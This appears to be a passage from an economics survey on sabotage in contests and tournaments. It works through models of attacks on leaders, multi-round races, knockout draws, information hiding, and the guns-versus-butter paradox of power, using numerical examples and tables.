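In Münster's model, the contestants who are best at producing attract the most sabotage, regardless of how good they are at sabotage themselves. Chen's *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (2003) also finds that abler employees suffer more attacks. But Münster explains that in Chen's model, the attacks depend on how good someone is at producing relative to how good they are at sabotage.

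To derive this result, suppose that in an hour contestant i can either produce aᵢ units of output or direct bᵢ units of attack at a rival. Each further attack on the same victim does less damage. Let dⱼ be the amount of attack needed to destroy one more unit of contestant j's output, so a high dⱼ means that j is already under heavy attack.

As only differences in output matter, producing one more unit is worth exactly as much as destroying one unit of every rival's output. Producing the unit takes 1/aᵢ hours. Destroying a unit of every rival's output takes the sum of the rivals' d values divided by bᵢ. In an interior equilibrium these times must be equal, since the contestant would otherwise switch to the quicker method. Therefore

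sum of dⱼ over all rivals of i = bᵢ/aᵢ.

If a contestant is comparatively good at sabotage (a high b/a), its rivals' d values must have a high sum. Comparing the equations for all the contestants shows that its own d, which is not part of that sum, must be low.

Suppose the best producer of three contestants has b/a = 1 and each of the others has b/a = 0.8. The three equations then give d = 0.3 for the best producer and d = 0.5 for each of the others, so the best producer is attacked least. If all three were equally good at sabotage, the best producer would have the lowest b/a and be attacked most, as in Münster's model.

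Like most researchers in this area, Chen assumes that an interior equilibrium exists, though it will not for every combination of skills. Still, the result shows that a leader's skill at production is not enough to predict how heavily rivals will attack it.

### Exposure to damage

Contestants also differ in how easily others can harm them. Münster extends his model to include "easy victims", who lose more output from each unit of sabotage. In an interior equilibrium, a contestant who is harder to harm is more likely to win than one who is easier to harm, regardless of how productive either is.

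The size of this effect is easy to calculate when luck follows a Gumbel distribution, because the gain from destroying a unit of a rival's output is then proportional to that rival's chance of winning. Attackers shift their sabotage between rivals until each rival's exposure (the damage suffered per attack) multiplied by their chance of winning is the same. A contestant who is half as exposed as the others therefore has twice their chance. With three equally able contestants, the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%.

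Protection can therefore restore a leader's advantage. In the previous section's worked case, the followers' costs were 25% higher than the leader's, and sabotage reduced the leader's chance of winning from 49% to 33%. Now suppose each unit of sabotage against the leader does half as much damage. The followers aim all their sabotage at the leader, but the leader still wins about 52% of the time. This is slightly better than the 49% without sabotage, because the leader's attacks on its followers still do full damage.

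Productive contestants are not always well protected. Münster points out that new employees may be easy to sabotage because they rely on colleagues for information about the job. He also cites psychological studies that describe some victims of workplace bullying as unassertive or bad at handling conflict. These victims fit his extension, while the conscientious victims fit his main model.

If the contestants are teams, the best way to sabotage the leading team may be to target a weak member. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model of two competing teams in which each may direct all its sabotage at the other's least able member. Suppose a team's output is the product of its two members' contributions, 4 and 2, so it produces 8. Taking one unit from the stronger member leaves 3 × 2 = 6, while taking one from the weaker leaves 4 × 1 = 4.

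### Coordinating the attack

Even followers who all want to bring down the leader have to decide how much sabotage each will do. Münster describes his model as a coordination game with many possible solutions. In the worked case, each follower has 0.4 units of sabotage to distribute, and the contestants' chances of winning are equal when the leader receives 0.567 units in total. A follower then gains the same from attacking either rival, so it has no particular reason to choose the division that keeps the chances equal.

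If each follower splits its sabotage equally between its two rivals, the leader receives 0.4 units and wins 42% of the time. If each directs all its sabotage at the leader, the leader receives 0.8 units and wins 23% of the time. Each follower would wish it had attacked the leader more in the first case and less in the second. Followers can correct this mistake if they compete repeatedly and can see what the others do, but not in a single contest with hidden sabotage.

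To sabotage the leader, followers also need to know who is ahead. Münster notes that people who do not work closely together may be unable to identify their strongest rival. This gives a firm another reason to keep candidates for promotion apart, because the best candidate is then more likely to win. A leader may protect itself in the same way by concealing its progress.

The leader can also benefit from a tacit bargain, as in the sequential three-way duel where the two better shots pass and force the weakest to fire. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* obtains this result by letting each player's plan depend on earlier shots, and not only on who is still alive and whose turn it is. The best shot never misses, and the players follow these rules:

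- The best shot passes as long as the second-best has not fired at him.
- If both pass, the weakest chooses his target at random.
- If he fires at the best shot and misses, the second-best passes on his next turn. If he fires at the second-best and misses, the second-best sometimes passes and sometimes fires at the best.

The last rule gives the weakest a reason to fire at the second-best. Even if he misses, the second-best may then kill the best shot, leaving the weakest to fire first in a duel. The best shot gains whenever the weakest fires at the second-best. But the arrangement is fragile because it depends on how each player expects the others to respond.

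### Which contests favour which result

Münster's result fits a contest between three colleagues for a single promotion. They know who is ahead, coming second is worth nothing, and each can do the others similar harm. Konrad's result fits twenty lobbies competing for influence, where extra effort improves a lobby's chances a little. If the lobbies are equally strong, each gains only a nineteenth as much from destroying a unit of a rival's lobbying as from adding a unit of its own.

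Many contests have some features that expose the leader to attack and others that protect it. A leader with two rivals has reason to expect attacks if the highest output wins, but it can keep most of its advantage if it is harder to damage than they are. A leader with many rivals is usually safer, because each would rather leave the attack to the others. That protection weakens if one rival can destroy most of the leader's output by itself, because that rival's share of the benefit may then be large enough to justify the attack.

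## Whether sabotage revives competition or saps it

A large lead can discourage both sides, and followers can remove it by sabotage. Whether this restores the intensity of competition depends on what intensity means, because sabotage can even out the odds and raise spending while reducing what the contestants produce together.

### Spending, output and odds

In the earlier lottery with a prize of 36, a leader with a unit cost of 1 produces 8 units and a follower with a unit cost of 2 produces 4, so the odds are 2 to 1. If the follower doubles the leader's unit cost before they choose their efforts, the odds become even and each side spends 9 instead of 8, which raises combined spending from 44% to 50% of the prize. But combined output falls from 12 units to 9, because the leader cuts its output almost by half while the follower produces only slightly more.

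| | Unit costs | Outputs | Leader's chance | Combined spending | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 1 and 2 | 8 and 4 | 2/3 | 16 | 12 |
| Follower doubles leader's cost | 2 and 2 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 1/2 | 18 | 9 |
| Leader raises follower's cost to 5 | 1 and 5 | 5 and 1 | 5/6 | 10 | 6 |
| Each doubles the other's cost | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 | 2/3 | 16 | 6 |

The table follows from two formulas. Combined spending on effort equals 2 · V · p₁ · p₂, which is highest when the chances are even. Combined output is V/(c₁ + c₂), as before, so it falls whenever anyone's costs rise. Sabotage that levels this contest therefore always raises spending and lowers output.

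Both changes are greater when the lead is larger. If each unit of output costs the follower 5 and the leader 1, and sabotage raises the leader's cost to 5, combined spending rises from 10 to 18 while total output falls from 6 units to 3.6.

The last two rows show that sabotage does not always make a contest more even. If the leader attacks, the gap widens, and spending and output both fall. If each side doubles the other's cost, output halves but the odds and spending stay the same, so someone who looked only at those two would miss the damage.

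These figures leave out the cost of the sabotage. This follower would gain 5 from levelling the contest, and if it spent that much on sabotage, the two sides' total spending would rise from 16 to 23.

The pattern is similar in Münster's tournament. In the earlier case of one leader and two followers whose costs are 25% higher, sabotage lowers the leader's effort from 1.12 to 1. Each follower then has a better chance of winning and raises its effort from 0.68 to 0.8. Total effort rises slightly, from 2.5 to 2.6, but sabotage destroys so much output that only 1.3 survives, down from 2.5 without sabotage. The combined cost of effort and sabotage rises by a third.

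### How the leader responds to different kinds of damage

Sabotage that destroys half the leader's output has the same effect on the odds as doubling its costs, because the leader must now produce two units to keep one. The leader's effort rises from 8 units to 9, or from 22% to 25% of the prize, but only 4.5 units survive. Someone who counted only hours worked would conclude that sabotage had spurred the leader on, even though its usable output had nearly halved.

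Heavier damage eventually discourages the leader. If sabotage destroys three quarters of its output, the leader becomes the less likely winner, and its effort falls back to 8 units, of which 2 survive. Still heavier damage reduces its effort below the original level.

Sabotage that destroys a fixed amount works differently again. If the leader knows it will lose 4 units whatever it does, its best response is to produce 12 units instead of 8, because each unit still costs 1. It is left with the same 8 units as before, so the odds do not change.

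| Damage to the leader | Leader's effort | Leader's surviving output | Follower's output | Combined spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Unit cost doubled | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Half of output destroyed | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 4 units destroyed, expected | 12 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 units destroyed, by surprise | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

In the last row, the follower destroys the same 4 units after both sides have finished working. This evens the odds, but neither side works harder, because it is too late to respond. A fixed amount of damage can level this contest or intensify it, but not both. The leader can replace everything it expects to lose only because its unit cost is constant. If each further unit cost more than the last, the leader would replace only part of the loss, and damage it expected would also narrow the gap.

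### Why the prospect of sabotage can reduce effort

In the calculations so far, sabotage comes from outside the contest. Contestants who can both work and sabotage must also decide how to divide their resources between the two.

Amegashie's 2013 overview includes a simple model of the choice between effort and sabotage. Two equal contestants compete for the highest output, which also depends on luck, and the burden on each depends on the sum of its effort and its sabotage. A unit of either has the same effect on the odds, so the possibility of sabotage does not change the sum, and every unit of sabotage replaces a unit of effort. Suppose each contestant would put in 10 units of effort if sabotage were impossible, and instead puts in 6 of effort and 4 of sabotage. Each contestant's output, before luck, is then 2, its own 6 units of effort minus the other's 4 of sabotage. Combined output falls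 from 20 to 4, while the burden on each contestant and the odds stay the same. The model determines each contestant's total but not how it is split between effort and sabotage, so it can't be used to predict how much output will be lost.

A larger prize can lead to more sabotage. *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012) studies a contest in which players can first raise each other's unit costs through sabotage and then choose their productive effort. When the prize is small, the players don't sabotage, and they work harder as it grows. Once their effort reaches a threshold, it stops rising, and further increases in the prize lead only to more sabotage.

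A calculation under the lottery rule produces the same pattern. Two equal contestants start with a unit cost of 1, and before they compete, each can raise the other's unit cost by spending 3 for every 1 added. In an even contest, a small increase in the rival's unit cost is worth that increase multiplied by the contestant's own output. Sabotage is therefore profitable when output exceeds 3 units, and it continues until higher costs bring output back down to 3. The table shows the stable outcome in which both contestants behave identically.

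| Prize | Unit cost after sabotage | Output of each | Spent on effort by each | Spent on sabotage by each | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 24 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 36 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

With sabotage, raising the prize from 12 to 36 adds nothing to output and leaves the contestants no better off, because they use up the whole increase competing for it. Without sabotage, a prize of 36 would lead each to produce 9 units and give each a payoff of 9. At that prize, each spends 9 on effort with or without sabotage, but sabotage cuts the resulting output to a third.

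Other models do not have this ceiling. In Lazear's model, as Amegashie's overview explains, effort and sabotage both keep rising with the prize, so sabotage displaces only some of the extra effort. In Chen's model, a larger prize raises effort and leaves sabotage unchanged, but this depends on a special linearity assumption. The effect of a larger prize on output therefore depends heavily on how quickly the costs of effort and sabotage rise.

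Close contests take a lot of effort, so contestants may also have a reason to avoid them by helping a rival. Matthias Kräkel considered such help alongside sabotage in *Helping and Sabotaging in Tournaments* (2005). *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) describes a model of his as having two stages, with the contest for the prize only in the second. Help given beforehand could make the contest so uneven that both sides put in less effort.

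Under the lottery rule, two equal contestants for a prize of 36 each spend 9. If one helps the other cut its unit cost from 1 to 0.2, each spends 5. Their combined payoff rises from 18 to 26, but the helper's share falls from 9 to 1, so avoiding a close fight is not a good enough reason to help without something in return. It can be a good reason for a bargain. With a fixed payment of 10 from the other contestant, for example, the helper would end up with 11 and the other with 15.

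### An experiment without prize money

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, tested how the chance to sabotage affects people when there is no prize money. Their 585 participants, students in Rennes and Lyon, worked in groups of three on a dull task, turning numbers into letters for up to two minutes at a time. Everyone received the same flat wage, worth one euro per period, and could stop whenever they liked and read the magazines provided. The computer formed new groups before each of the ten periods in a session.

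In the baseline version, participants saw only their own score. In the ranking version, they also saw the scores of the other two. A third version added sabotage. After the work was done, participants could pay 0.05 euros for each unit they removed from another's score. Victims lost no money and did not learn who had sabotaged them. In a fourth version, participants could instead pay the same price to inflate their own score.

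| Version | Average score from work | Average final score | Share of cases with no work at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.15 | 23.15 | 7.8% |
| Ranking | 28.84 | 28.84 | 0.6% |
| Ranking with sabotage | 25.51 | 25.09 | 8.2% |
| Ranking with self-inflation | 28.14 | 28.99 | 6.2% |

Ranking alone raised output by a quarter. Charness and colleagues conclude that the chance to sabotage completely offset this gain, though by their averages about a third of it remained. Of the 3.75 units lost compared with ranking alone, sabotage destroyed only 0.42. Participants never produced the other 3.33, almost nine tenths of the loss.

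Participants reacted strongly to sabotage, even though it was fairly rare. In any one period, about 7% of them paid to sabotage someone, although 35% did so at least once during the session. Those who were sabotaged worked less in the next period. Participants who never sabotaged anyone also produced less than people in the ranking version, even in periods when nobody sabotaged them. Saboteurs tended to work harder, whereas in Amegashie's simple model sabotage replaces effort.

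The self-inflation version helps to show whether participants lost heart because the ranking was no longer honest or because their own work was under threat. If dishonesty alone were the cause, they should have worked less in this version too. On average they hardly did, although they bought about twice as many units as the saboteurs destroyed. This suggests, though not conclusively, that the threat to their own work mattered more, as the difference in effort between this version and the sabotage version is only weakly significant.

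The experiment tested the effect of status alone, and it had no clear leader at the start whom sabotage could bring back within reach. It is therefore more informative about how sabotage discourages effort than about how it levels a contest. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a similar loss of effort when pay was at stake. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, participants judged one another's work and could improve their own position by understating the amount or quality of a rival's work. They did so, and people worked less because they expected unfair reports.

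### When each effect is stronger

Levelling can revive effort only if there was a large gap to begin with. Between equals, no effort has been lost, and if one doubles the other's cost, the contest becomes unequal and spending and output both fall. The students in the experiment, whom the computer grouped at random, were closer to equals than to contestants facing a dominant leader.

The revival also depends on followers believing that the leader is within reach and learning of the damage in time to act on it. The leader will keep working if extra work still improves its chances, as when it can make up a fixed loss. It has less reason to do so if performing better only attracts a heavier attack. In contests with several rounds, the prospect of such attacks can lead contestants to hold back early on.

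An outside threat can also make people work harder. *Threat of sabotage as a driver of collective action* (De Jaegher, 2022) models several people contributing to a joint effort against an adversary, who does best to attack the smallest contribution. Anyone who slackens therefore becomes the target, which makes additional work by that person more valuable. This can keep everyone's effort high. If their contributions depend strongly enough on one another, the contributors are even better off with the adversary than without. But they share a goal, whereas in a contest each gains from the others' failure. The result may apply to a team under attack from a rival team, but it gives no reason to expect more effort from individuals who are attacking each other.

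More even contests can encourage sabotage. Handicap horse races give the better horses more weight to carry so that the field finishes closer together. In a study of British racing discussed by Chowdhury and Gürtler, Brown and Chowdhury found that handicaps reduced the best horse's chance of winning, but that jockeys in these races were more likely to interfere with other horses. A first act of sabotage that levels a contest may therefore increase the incentive for a second, and the extra competition may lead to more sabotage rather than more work.

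An organiser who sets the prize has to weigh the extra effort it encourages against the damage from sabotage. Liu and colleagues calculate the best gap between the winner's and loser's pay when the contestants are equal and sabotage destroys a share of output. The gap should be smaller when sabotage is more effective and larger when sabotage is harder to carry out. If the organiser cannot achieve the ideal level of output, it should tolerate some sabotage only if sabotage is both relatively easy and ineffective, because preventing it would then mean cutting the reward for work to avoid minor damage.

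### When less effort is a gain

Whether society should want more effort depends on what the contestants produce. In a race to develop a medicine, lost output also harms people outside the contest. The economist William Baumol argued that when a firm sabotages a rival's research, the damage includes the benefits that the rival's invention would have brought to others.

Lobbying is different, because much of the effort only decides who gets a benefit that already exists. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage may then do some good by discouraging that effort. In one of their examples, an employee seeks promotion by flattering or bribing the boss, but gives up when colleagues start to undermine these attempts. In another, a politician exposes a rival's lies, which harms the rival's campaign but also informs voters and makes lying less attractive in future. The argument is weaker where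 lobbying itself provides useful information, as some economists believe it does.

Even when effort is wasteful, sabotage reduces the waste only if it lowers the contestants' total spending. In the first example, levelling the contest would raise spending on lobbying from 16 to 18, before counting the cost of the sabotage. In the two-stage calculation with a prize of 36, sabotage cuts each side's output from 9 units to 3 but raises its total spending from 9 to 15. The lobbyists waste more than before, although their output alone would suggest that they had largely given up.

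If the output is dangerous, producing less of it can justify higher spending. Suppose the 12 units in the first example are weapons and the follower pays 4 to double the leader's unit cost. The two sides then build 3 fewer weapons and spend 6 more in total. If the prize is worth the same to society whoever wins it, the sabotage is a net gain when each weapon avoided would have caused more than 2 of harm.

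The calculation changes if the danger lies in the production process, as it does when a factory handles explosives. Sabotage that doubles the leader's unit cost reduces the two sides' combined production of weapons from 12 units to 9. Sabotage that destroys half the leader's finished output also leaves 9 units, but the two sides first produce 13.5, so they do more dangerous work than they would have without sabotage.

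## Attacking future rivals before they become dangerous

In a contest with several rounds, a contestant may have reason to attack someone who is not yet a threat. The target may be a strong player the saboteur would not meet until a later round, or a trailing contestant who would benefit if the leaders fought each other at the end. Contestants can also foresee attacks in later rounds, and may hold back early to avoid them.

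### Helping a future rival's opponent

Amegashie and Runkel work out which semi-finalists in a knockout would spend resources to get a weak opponent in the final. Four players compete in two semi-finals, and the winners meet in the final. The players differ only in how much they value the prize, which has the same effect here as a difference in ability. Before the semi-finals, each player can help the weaker player in the other semi-final, for instance by paying part of that player's costs. Amegashie and Runkel call this indirect sabotage because its purpose is to knock out the stronger player. In their model it works as well as harming the stronger player directly, and they suggest that it may be more socially acceptable in real life.

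Amegashie and Runkel mention Howard Dean, an early favourite for the Democratic nomination in the 2004 US presidential election, as a possible target of an attack on a future rival. Media friendly to President Bush ran several negative reports about Dean during the primaries, and he lost to John Kerry. They admit that Dean may simply have lacked support among Democrats.

Each match in the model is an all-pay auction. Suppose players 1 to 4 value the prize at 40, 30, 20 and 10. In a final against player 2, player 1 could guarantee a win by bidding just over 30, the most player 2 would ever pay, and keep almost 10. In equilibrium, her expected payoff is 10 and player 2's is zero. The same rule applies in any final, where the stronger player expects the difference between the two valuations and the weaker player expects nothing. The model adds a very small payment for reaching the final, so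 that every player has some reason to try in the semi-finals.

Now let player 1 meet player 3 in one semi-final, while player 2 meets player 4 in the other. Working backwards from the final shows how much each player would gain from a change of opponent there:

| Player | Result wanted in the other semi-final | Payoff in the final | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 4 beats player 2 | 30 instead of 10 | 20 |
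| 2 | Player 3 beats player 1 | 10 instead of 0 | 10 |
| 3 | Player 4 beats player 2 | 10 instead of 0 | 10 |
| 4 | None | 0 in either case | 0 |

Player 1 has the most to gain, and in equilibrium only she spends anything, putting 2.5 towards helping player 4. Player 3, who faces player 1 in one semi-final, values a place in the final less than she does, so player 3 expects to gain nothing from that match and spends nothing to influence the other semi-final. Player 2 also expects to gain nothing and spends nothing, because player 1's help makes player 4 the stronger bidder in the match between players 2 and 4.

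This reasoning requires the gap between the two strongest players to be at least as large as the gap between the second and third:

V₁ − V₂ ≥ V₂ − V₃.

Player 2 would never spend more than V₂ − V₃ on helping player 3, because that is the most player 2 could gain. If the condition holds, even this much help cannot make player 3 value a place in the final more than player 1 does. Both gaps are 10 in the example, so the condition just holds.

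Without sabotage, players 1 and 2 almost certainly reach the final, and player 1's expected payoff is 10. With sabotage, player 4 beats player 2 71% of the time. Player 1's expected payoff rises to 14.6, after subtracting what she spends on sabotage, so she prefers a contest that allows it. But player 3 now has a good chance of an easy final, so player 3 tries harder and knocks her out 15% of the time. Player 1's chance of winning the prize still rises from 62.5% to 68%, while player 2's falls from 37.5% to 12%.

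Player 1 can benefit even if she wins less often. If the valuations were 100, 90, 80 and 70, sabotage would lower her overall chance of winning from 55% to 53%, but her payoff would rise by the same 4.6 because she would spend less effort on beating weaker opponents. The organiser loses in either case. With valuations of 40, 30, 20 and 10, effort in the semi-finals rises from almost nothing to 5.7, but effort in the final falls from 26.3 to 11.8, so total effort drops by a third.

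Whether anyone sabotages depends on the draw. If players 1 and 2 meet in one semi-final and players 3 and 4 in the other, nobody does. Players 1 and 2 would both rather face player 4 than player 3 in the final, and by the same amount. If player 1 sabotaged player 3 to help player 4, a place in the final would become more valuable to players 1 and 2 alike, and they would use up the extra value by competing harder against each other. Players 3 and 4 have no reason to interfere either, since they would gain nothing from a final against player 1 or player 2.

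In the remaining draw, player 1 meets player 4 and player 2 meets player 3. Player 2 has the most to gain from sabotage, because a final against player 4 is worth 20 and a final against player 1 is worth nothing. Amegashie and Runkel show that when players don't randomize, this draw has no equilibrium in which only the strongest player sabotages, or in which nobody does. A strong player's motive to sabotage therefore depends on where the other strong players are in the draw, and on whether a current opponent would share the benefit.

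### Why players who refuse to sabotage can do well

Tournaments with several rounds can also favour contestants who never sabotage. Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, studies a four-player knockout tournament in which players can sabotage only their current opponent. Two of the players refuse on principle, and each meets a saboteur in the semi-finals. Under certain conditions, the winner is more likely than not to be one of these two.

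Klunover's first example uses the lottery rule and a prize of 80. Sabotage destroys a fixed amount of effort and, as in the previous section, a player who expects the loss replaces it in full. Every final is therefore even, but a saboteur in the final spends 0.67 on damage that the opponent offsets. Players who refuse to sabotage save that amount, so reaching the final is worth 0.67 more to them and they try harder in the semi-final. They win 53.4% of their semi-finals and, since every final is even, one of them wins the prize 53.4% of the time.

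The advantage is small, and it shrinks to 50.5% in a second example, where luck is added to a measure of output. An organisation that promotes people this way may pick slightly more honest leaders than it would by lot, but saboteurs still have the higher expected payoff. In the first example, they expect 3.8 and the others about 3.5, because a player who meets a saboteur in the semi-final has to produce about 2 extra units just to replace the losses.

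### Standing still to avoid attack

In a knockout, the draw determines who can harm whom, but when all the contestants stay in the race until the end, they can choose their targets after seeing who is ahead. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2009) models such a race with three players and two rounds. In each round, a player can move one step forward at no cost and can also pay k to push one rival one step back. Everyone sees the positions between the rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize V, with ties decided by lot. The cost of sabotage, k, is less than an eighteenth of V.

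Let the prize be 36 and the cost of an attack 1. In the last round everyone moves forward, since this can only help. Whether they also attack, and whom, depends on the positions:

| Positions before the last round | Attacks in the last round | Expected payoffs, from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| All level | Each player attacks a different rival | 11, 11, 11 |
| Two level, the third one step behind | The front two attack each other, and the third attacks one of them at random | 8, 8, 17 |
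| Two level, the third at least two steps behind | The front two attack each other | 17, 17, 0 |
| One step between first and second, and between second and third | Both followers attack the leader, who attacks the second | 11, 11, 11 |
| Leader one step ahead of two level rivals | Both rivals attack the leader | 0, 17, 17 |
| Leader two steps ahead of two level rivals | Both rivals attack the leader, who attacks one of them | 17, 8, 8 |
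| Leader at least three steps ahead | None | 36, 0, 0 |

A player one step ahead of two tied rivals is certain to lose, because their two attacks leave the leader a step behind. With a lead of two steps, the same attacks only bring the leader level with them, and the leader then wins half the time by pushing one rival back. With a lead of three steps, the leader will win whatever the others do, so nobody uses sabotage.

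Now suppose all three start level with two rounds to go. If nobody acts in the first round, each expects 11. A player who moves forward alone will be one step ahead of both rivals and expects 0. Pushing a rival back without moving forward gives 7, and doing both gives 10. So nobody moves in the first round, even though moving is free. Without sabotage, all three would move in both rounds, taking six steps in total. With sabotage, they take only three steps, all in the last round, and three attacks cancel those steps, leaving a total output of zero.

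The outcome depends on whom the players expect their rivals to attack. Gürtler and Münster find another equilibrium in which everyone moves forward in the first round, because the players expect their rivals to treat a leader less harshly. Gürtler and Münster consider this equilibrium less plausible, since the player in front is the natural target.

Players also stand still in a more general model. Gürtler and Münster extend Münster's one-round model to any number of rounds and three or more players, without restricting moves to whole steps. If the last round has an interior equilibrium, all players enter it with the same chance of winning, and neither that chance nor the resources each player uses in that round depend on what happened before. Effort in earlier rounds therefore uses resources without improving a player's prospects, so nobody makes any.

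In the earlier example of one leader and two followers, suppose one follower carries over 0.2 units of output from a previous round. The players redirect their attacks until this follower suffers 0.5 units of sabotage instead of 0.367, and each player still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

A head start is useful only when it is too large for rivals to cancel. If all three contestants in that case have the leader's costs, each produces 1 unit of output and 0.5 units of sabotage in the last round. When one of them has a head start, the other two can together take 1 unit from that player, who takes only 0.25 from each of them. The player loses 0.75 more than each rival, so a head start of up to 0.75 is worthless and only the excess improves the player's chances.

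### Eliminating a straggler early

In most one-round models with a single prize, the weakest contestant is the least attractive target. When there is more than one round, the leaders may attack the weakest first. Suppose two players are level and the third is one step behind, with two rounds to go. If they were still in these positions before the last round, the front two would attack each other and the third would win half the time. Each of the front two would have an expected payoff of 8, and the third player would have one of 17.

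The front two can prevent this by pushing the straggler another step back in the first round. A straggler two steps behind can no longer win, and each of the front two then expects 17 instead of 8. In the equilibrium Gürtler and Münster describe, all three players move forward and, with the numbers used here, each of the front two attacks the straggler about 95% of the time. The straggler attacks each of them about 5% of the time. One attack on the straggler is enough unless the straggler hits back, so each of the front two occasionally leaves the attack to the other. In the three-way duel, the equivalent would be Smith and Brown shooting Jones before turning on each other.

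So far there is little evidence that leaders behave this way. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* used a natural experiment with professional teams that competed in two stages. Existing theory suggested that teams ahead after the first stage would try harder and might sabotage their rivals to protect the lead, while teams behind would take more risks. The results supported none of these predictions, which counts against the idea that leaders routinely sabotage to stay ahead. The study did not test whether two followers would combine against a leader, or two leaders against a straggler.

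### The most dangerous size of lead

Followers have the strongest incentive to attack when the leader is clearly ahead but still within reach. Suppose two players in Gürtler and Münster's race both attack the third in the last round. If all three were level, the attacks would raise the pair's combined expected winnings from 24 to the full 36, a gain of 12 before costs. If the third player were one step ahead, the gain would be 36, because the pair would otherwise be certain to lose. The gain falls to 18 if the lead is two steps and to zero if it is three.

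To gain a secure lead, a contestant must first pass through a range of smaller leads that attract attacks. If three players start level and two stand still in the first round, then for the third, staying put is worth 11, moving one step 0, two steps 17 and three steps 36. That player would give up as much as 6 to jump two steps and 25 to jump three, but would not take a single step even if it took no effort. Contestants therefore have more reason to hold back when progress comes in small, visible steps than when one breakthrough can put them out of reach. Gürtler and Münster note that if a round's work moved a player three steps forward, the equilibrium in which nobody moves would disappear.

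Followers have a motive for preventive sabotage, to stop the leader before the lead becomes secure. Suppose a leader who is two steps ahead will gain a third step before the next opportunity to attack. If the followers wait, they lose the whole 18 that an attack would have brought them.

The leader's safety also depends on whether the followers can coordinate. One attack is not enough against a lead of two steps, so a follower that expects the other to do nothing will do nothing too, and this outcome is also stable. Gürtler and Münster set it aside because both followers would do better if they agreed to attack. But followers who cannot communicate or do not trust each other may well fail to coordinate, which would make a lead of two steps as secure as a lead of three.

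With only two players, both work and sabotage in both rounds, because holding back does not divert the rival's attacks to someone else. As in the one-round models, a player in front also has less to fear from sabotage if the others mainly want to avoid last place. Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, favoured such contests, in which the worst performers lost their jobs.

Klunover (2023) studies penalties for sabotage, which can be added to this race as a higher cost per attack. Gürtler and Münster point out that everyone would work in both rounds if an attack cost more than a third of the prize, which is 12 in the example. An attack already costs 1, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 11. If the organiser detected one attack in ten, the fine would have to be more than 110, about three times the prize.

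### Hiding a lead

In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) show that an employer can stop workers from holding back early by concealing their performance until the contest is over. They also provide experimental evidence on such secrecy.

In the three-player race, a one-step lead is worth 35 if the other players cannot see it and 0 if they can. If one player takes a step in the first round without the others noticing, the others attack in the last round as if everyone were level. The leader then suffers one attack instead of two and is certain to win. If the organiser hides all the positions, every player has this reason to work in the first round. When they all do so, they are level again but have produced more.

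Hiding the standings does not stop sabotage. If players can attack only in the last round, secrecy raises their total output from zero to three steps, since they take six and destroy three. But if cheap attacks are possible in both rounds, in one equilibrium everyone works twice and attacks twice. Output is then zero again, and each player expects a payoff of 10 instead of 11. When the standings are visible, an early attack normally puts the attacker in front, where rivals can see the lead and punish it. Secrecy removes that deterrent, so it works best where early sabotage is difficult or expensive.

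The organiser must also be able to hide the fact that one contestant is well ahead. Gürtler and Harbring find that an organiser who cannot commit to a feedback policy in advance reveals interim results if the contestants' performances are not too different. Contestants who understand this can infer from silence that the gap is large. A contestant who knows they performed poorly can then guess that a rival is well ahead.

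Contestants have to protect themselves when no organiser controls the information. Gürtler and Münster contrast their race with a two-player contest in Junichiro Ishida's *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (2012), in which the players do not know each other's ability. A very able player has reason to hide that ability early on, because a good early result would invite sabotage later. Economists call this a ratchet effect, in which doing well now makes the next round harder. Gürtler and Münster's players hold back only if there are at least three of them, but uncertainty about ability can produce similar behaviour with two. Ishida also designs contracts that leave the players no reason to sabotage.

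A contestant can hide ability only by performing below it, which reduces output, while one who can hide results may keep working at full speed and reveal the lead only once rivals can no longer overcome it. This possibility also gives AI projects a motive for secrecy. But rivals who know this cannot take a lack of visible progress as a sign of safety, so they may attack on suspicion, even when their target has no lead.

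## Dividing resources between production, defence and attack

In the models so far, contestants could work or attack, but they could not put resources into defence. A contestant with fixed resources produces less when it diverts some of them to defence, so rivals can hold it back even if they never do any damage. Economists who study war and theft have modelled this choice. In their models, attackers usually seize a rival's goods instead of destroying them, which makes the attacker richer as well as the victim poorer.

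### The paradox of power

Suppose two countries each divide a budget between guns and butter, which stands for everything people consume. All the butter goes into a common pool, and whoever wins a war takes the whole pool. With budgets R₁ and R₂ and guns G₁ and G₂, country 1 expects to receive

G₁ʳ/(G₁ʳ + G₂ʳ) × (R₁ − G₁ + R₂ − G₂).

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, show that the two countries then buy the same number of guns, even if their budgets differ:

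G₁ = G₂ = r/(r + 1) × average budget.

If one country had more guns, its next gun would add less to its chance of winning. It would also lose more by shrinking the pool, because it would be more likely to win it. It would therefore move resources back into butter until the two were equally armed. With r = 1, the results are:

| Budgets | Guns | Butter produced | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
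| 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| 12 and 8 | 5 and 5 | 7 and 3 | 5 and 5 |
| 14 and 6 | 5 and 5 | 9 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| 16 and 4 | 4.9 and 4 | 11.1 and 0 | 6.1 and 4.9 |

In the third row, the poorer country spends 83% of its budget on guns and the richer one 36%. The poorer country loses little by producing less, since most of the butter comes from its rival. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, used this to explain why poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, and why political struggles redistribute income from rich to poor. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox.

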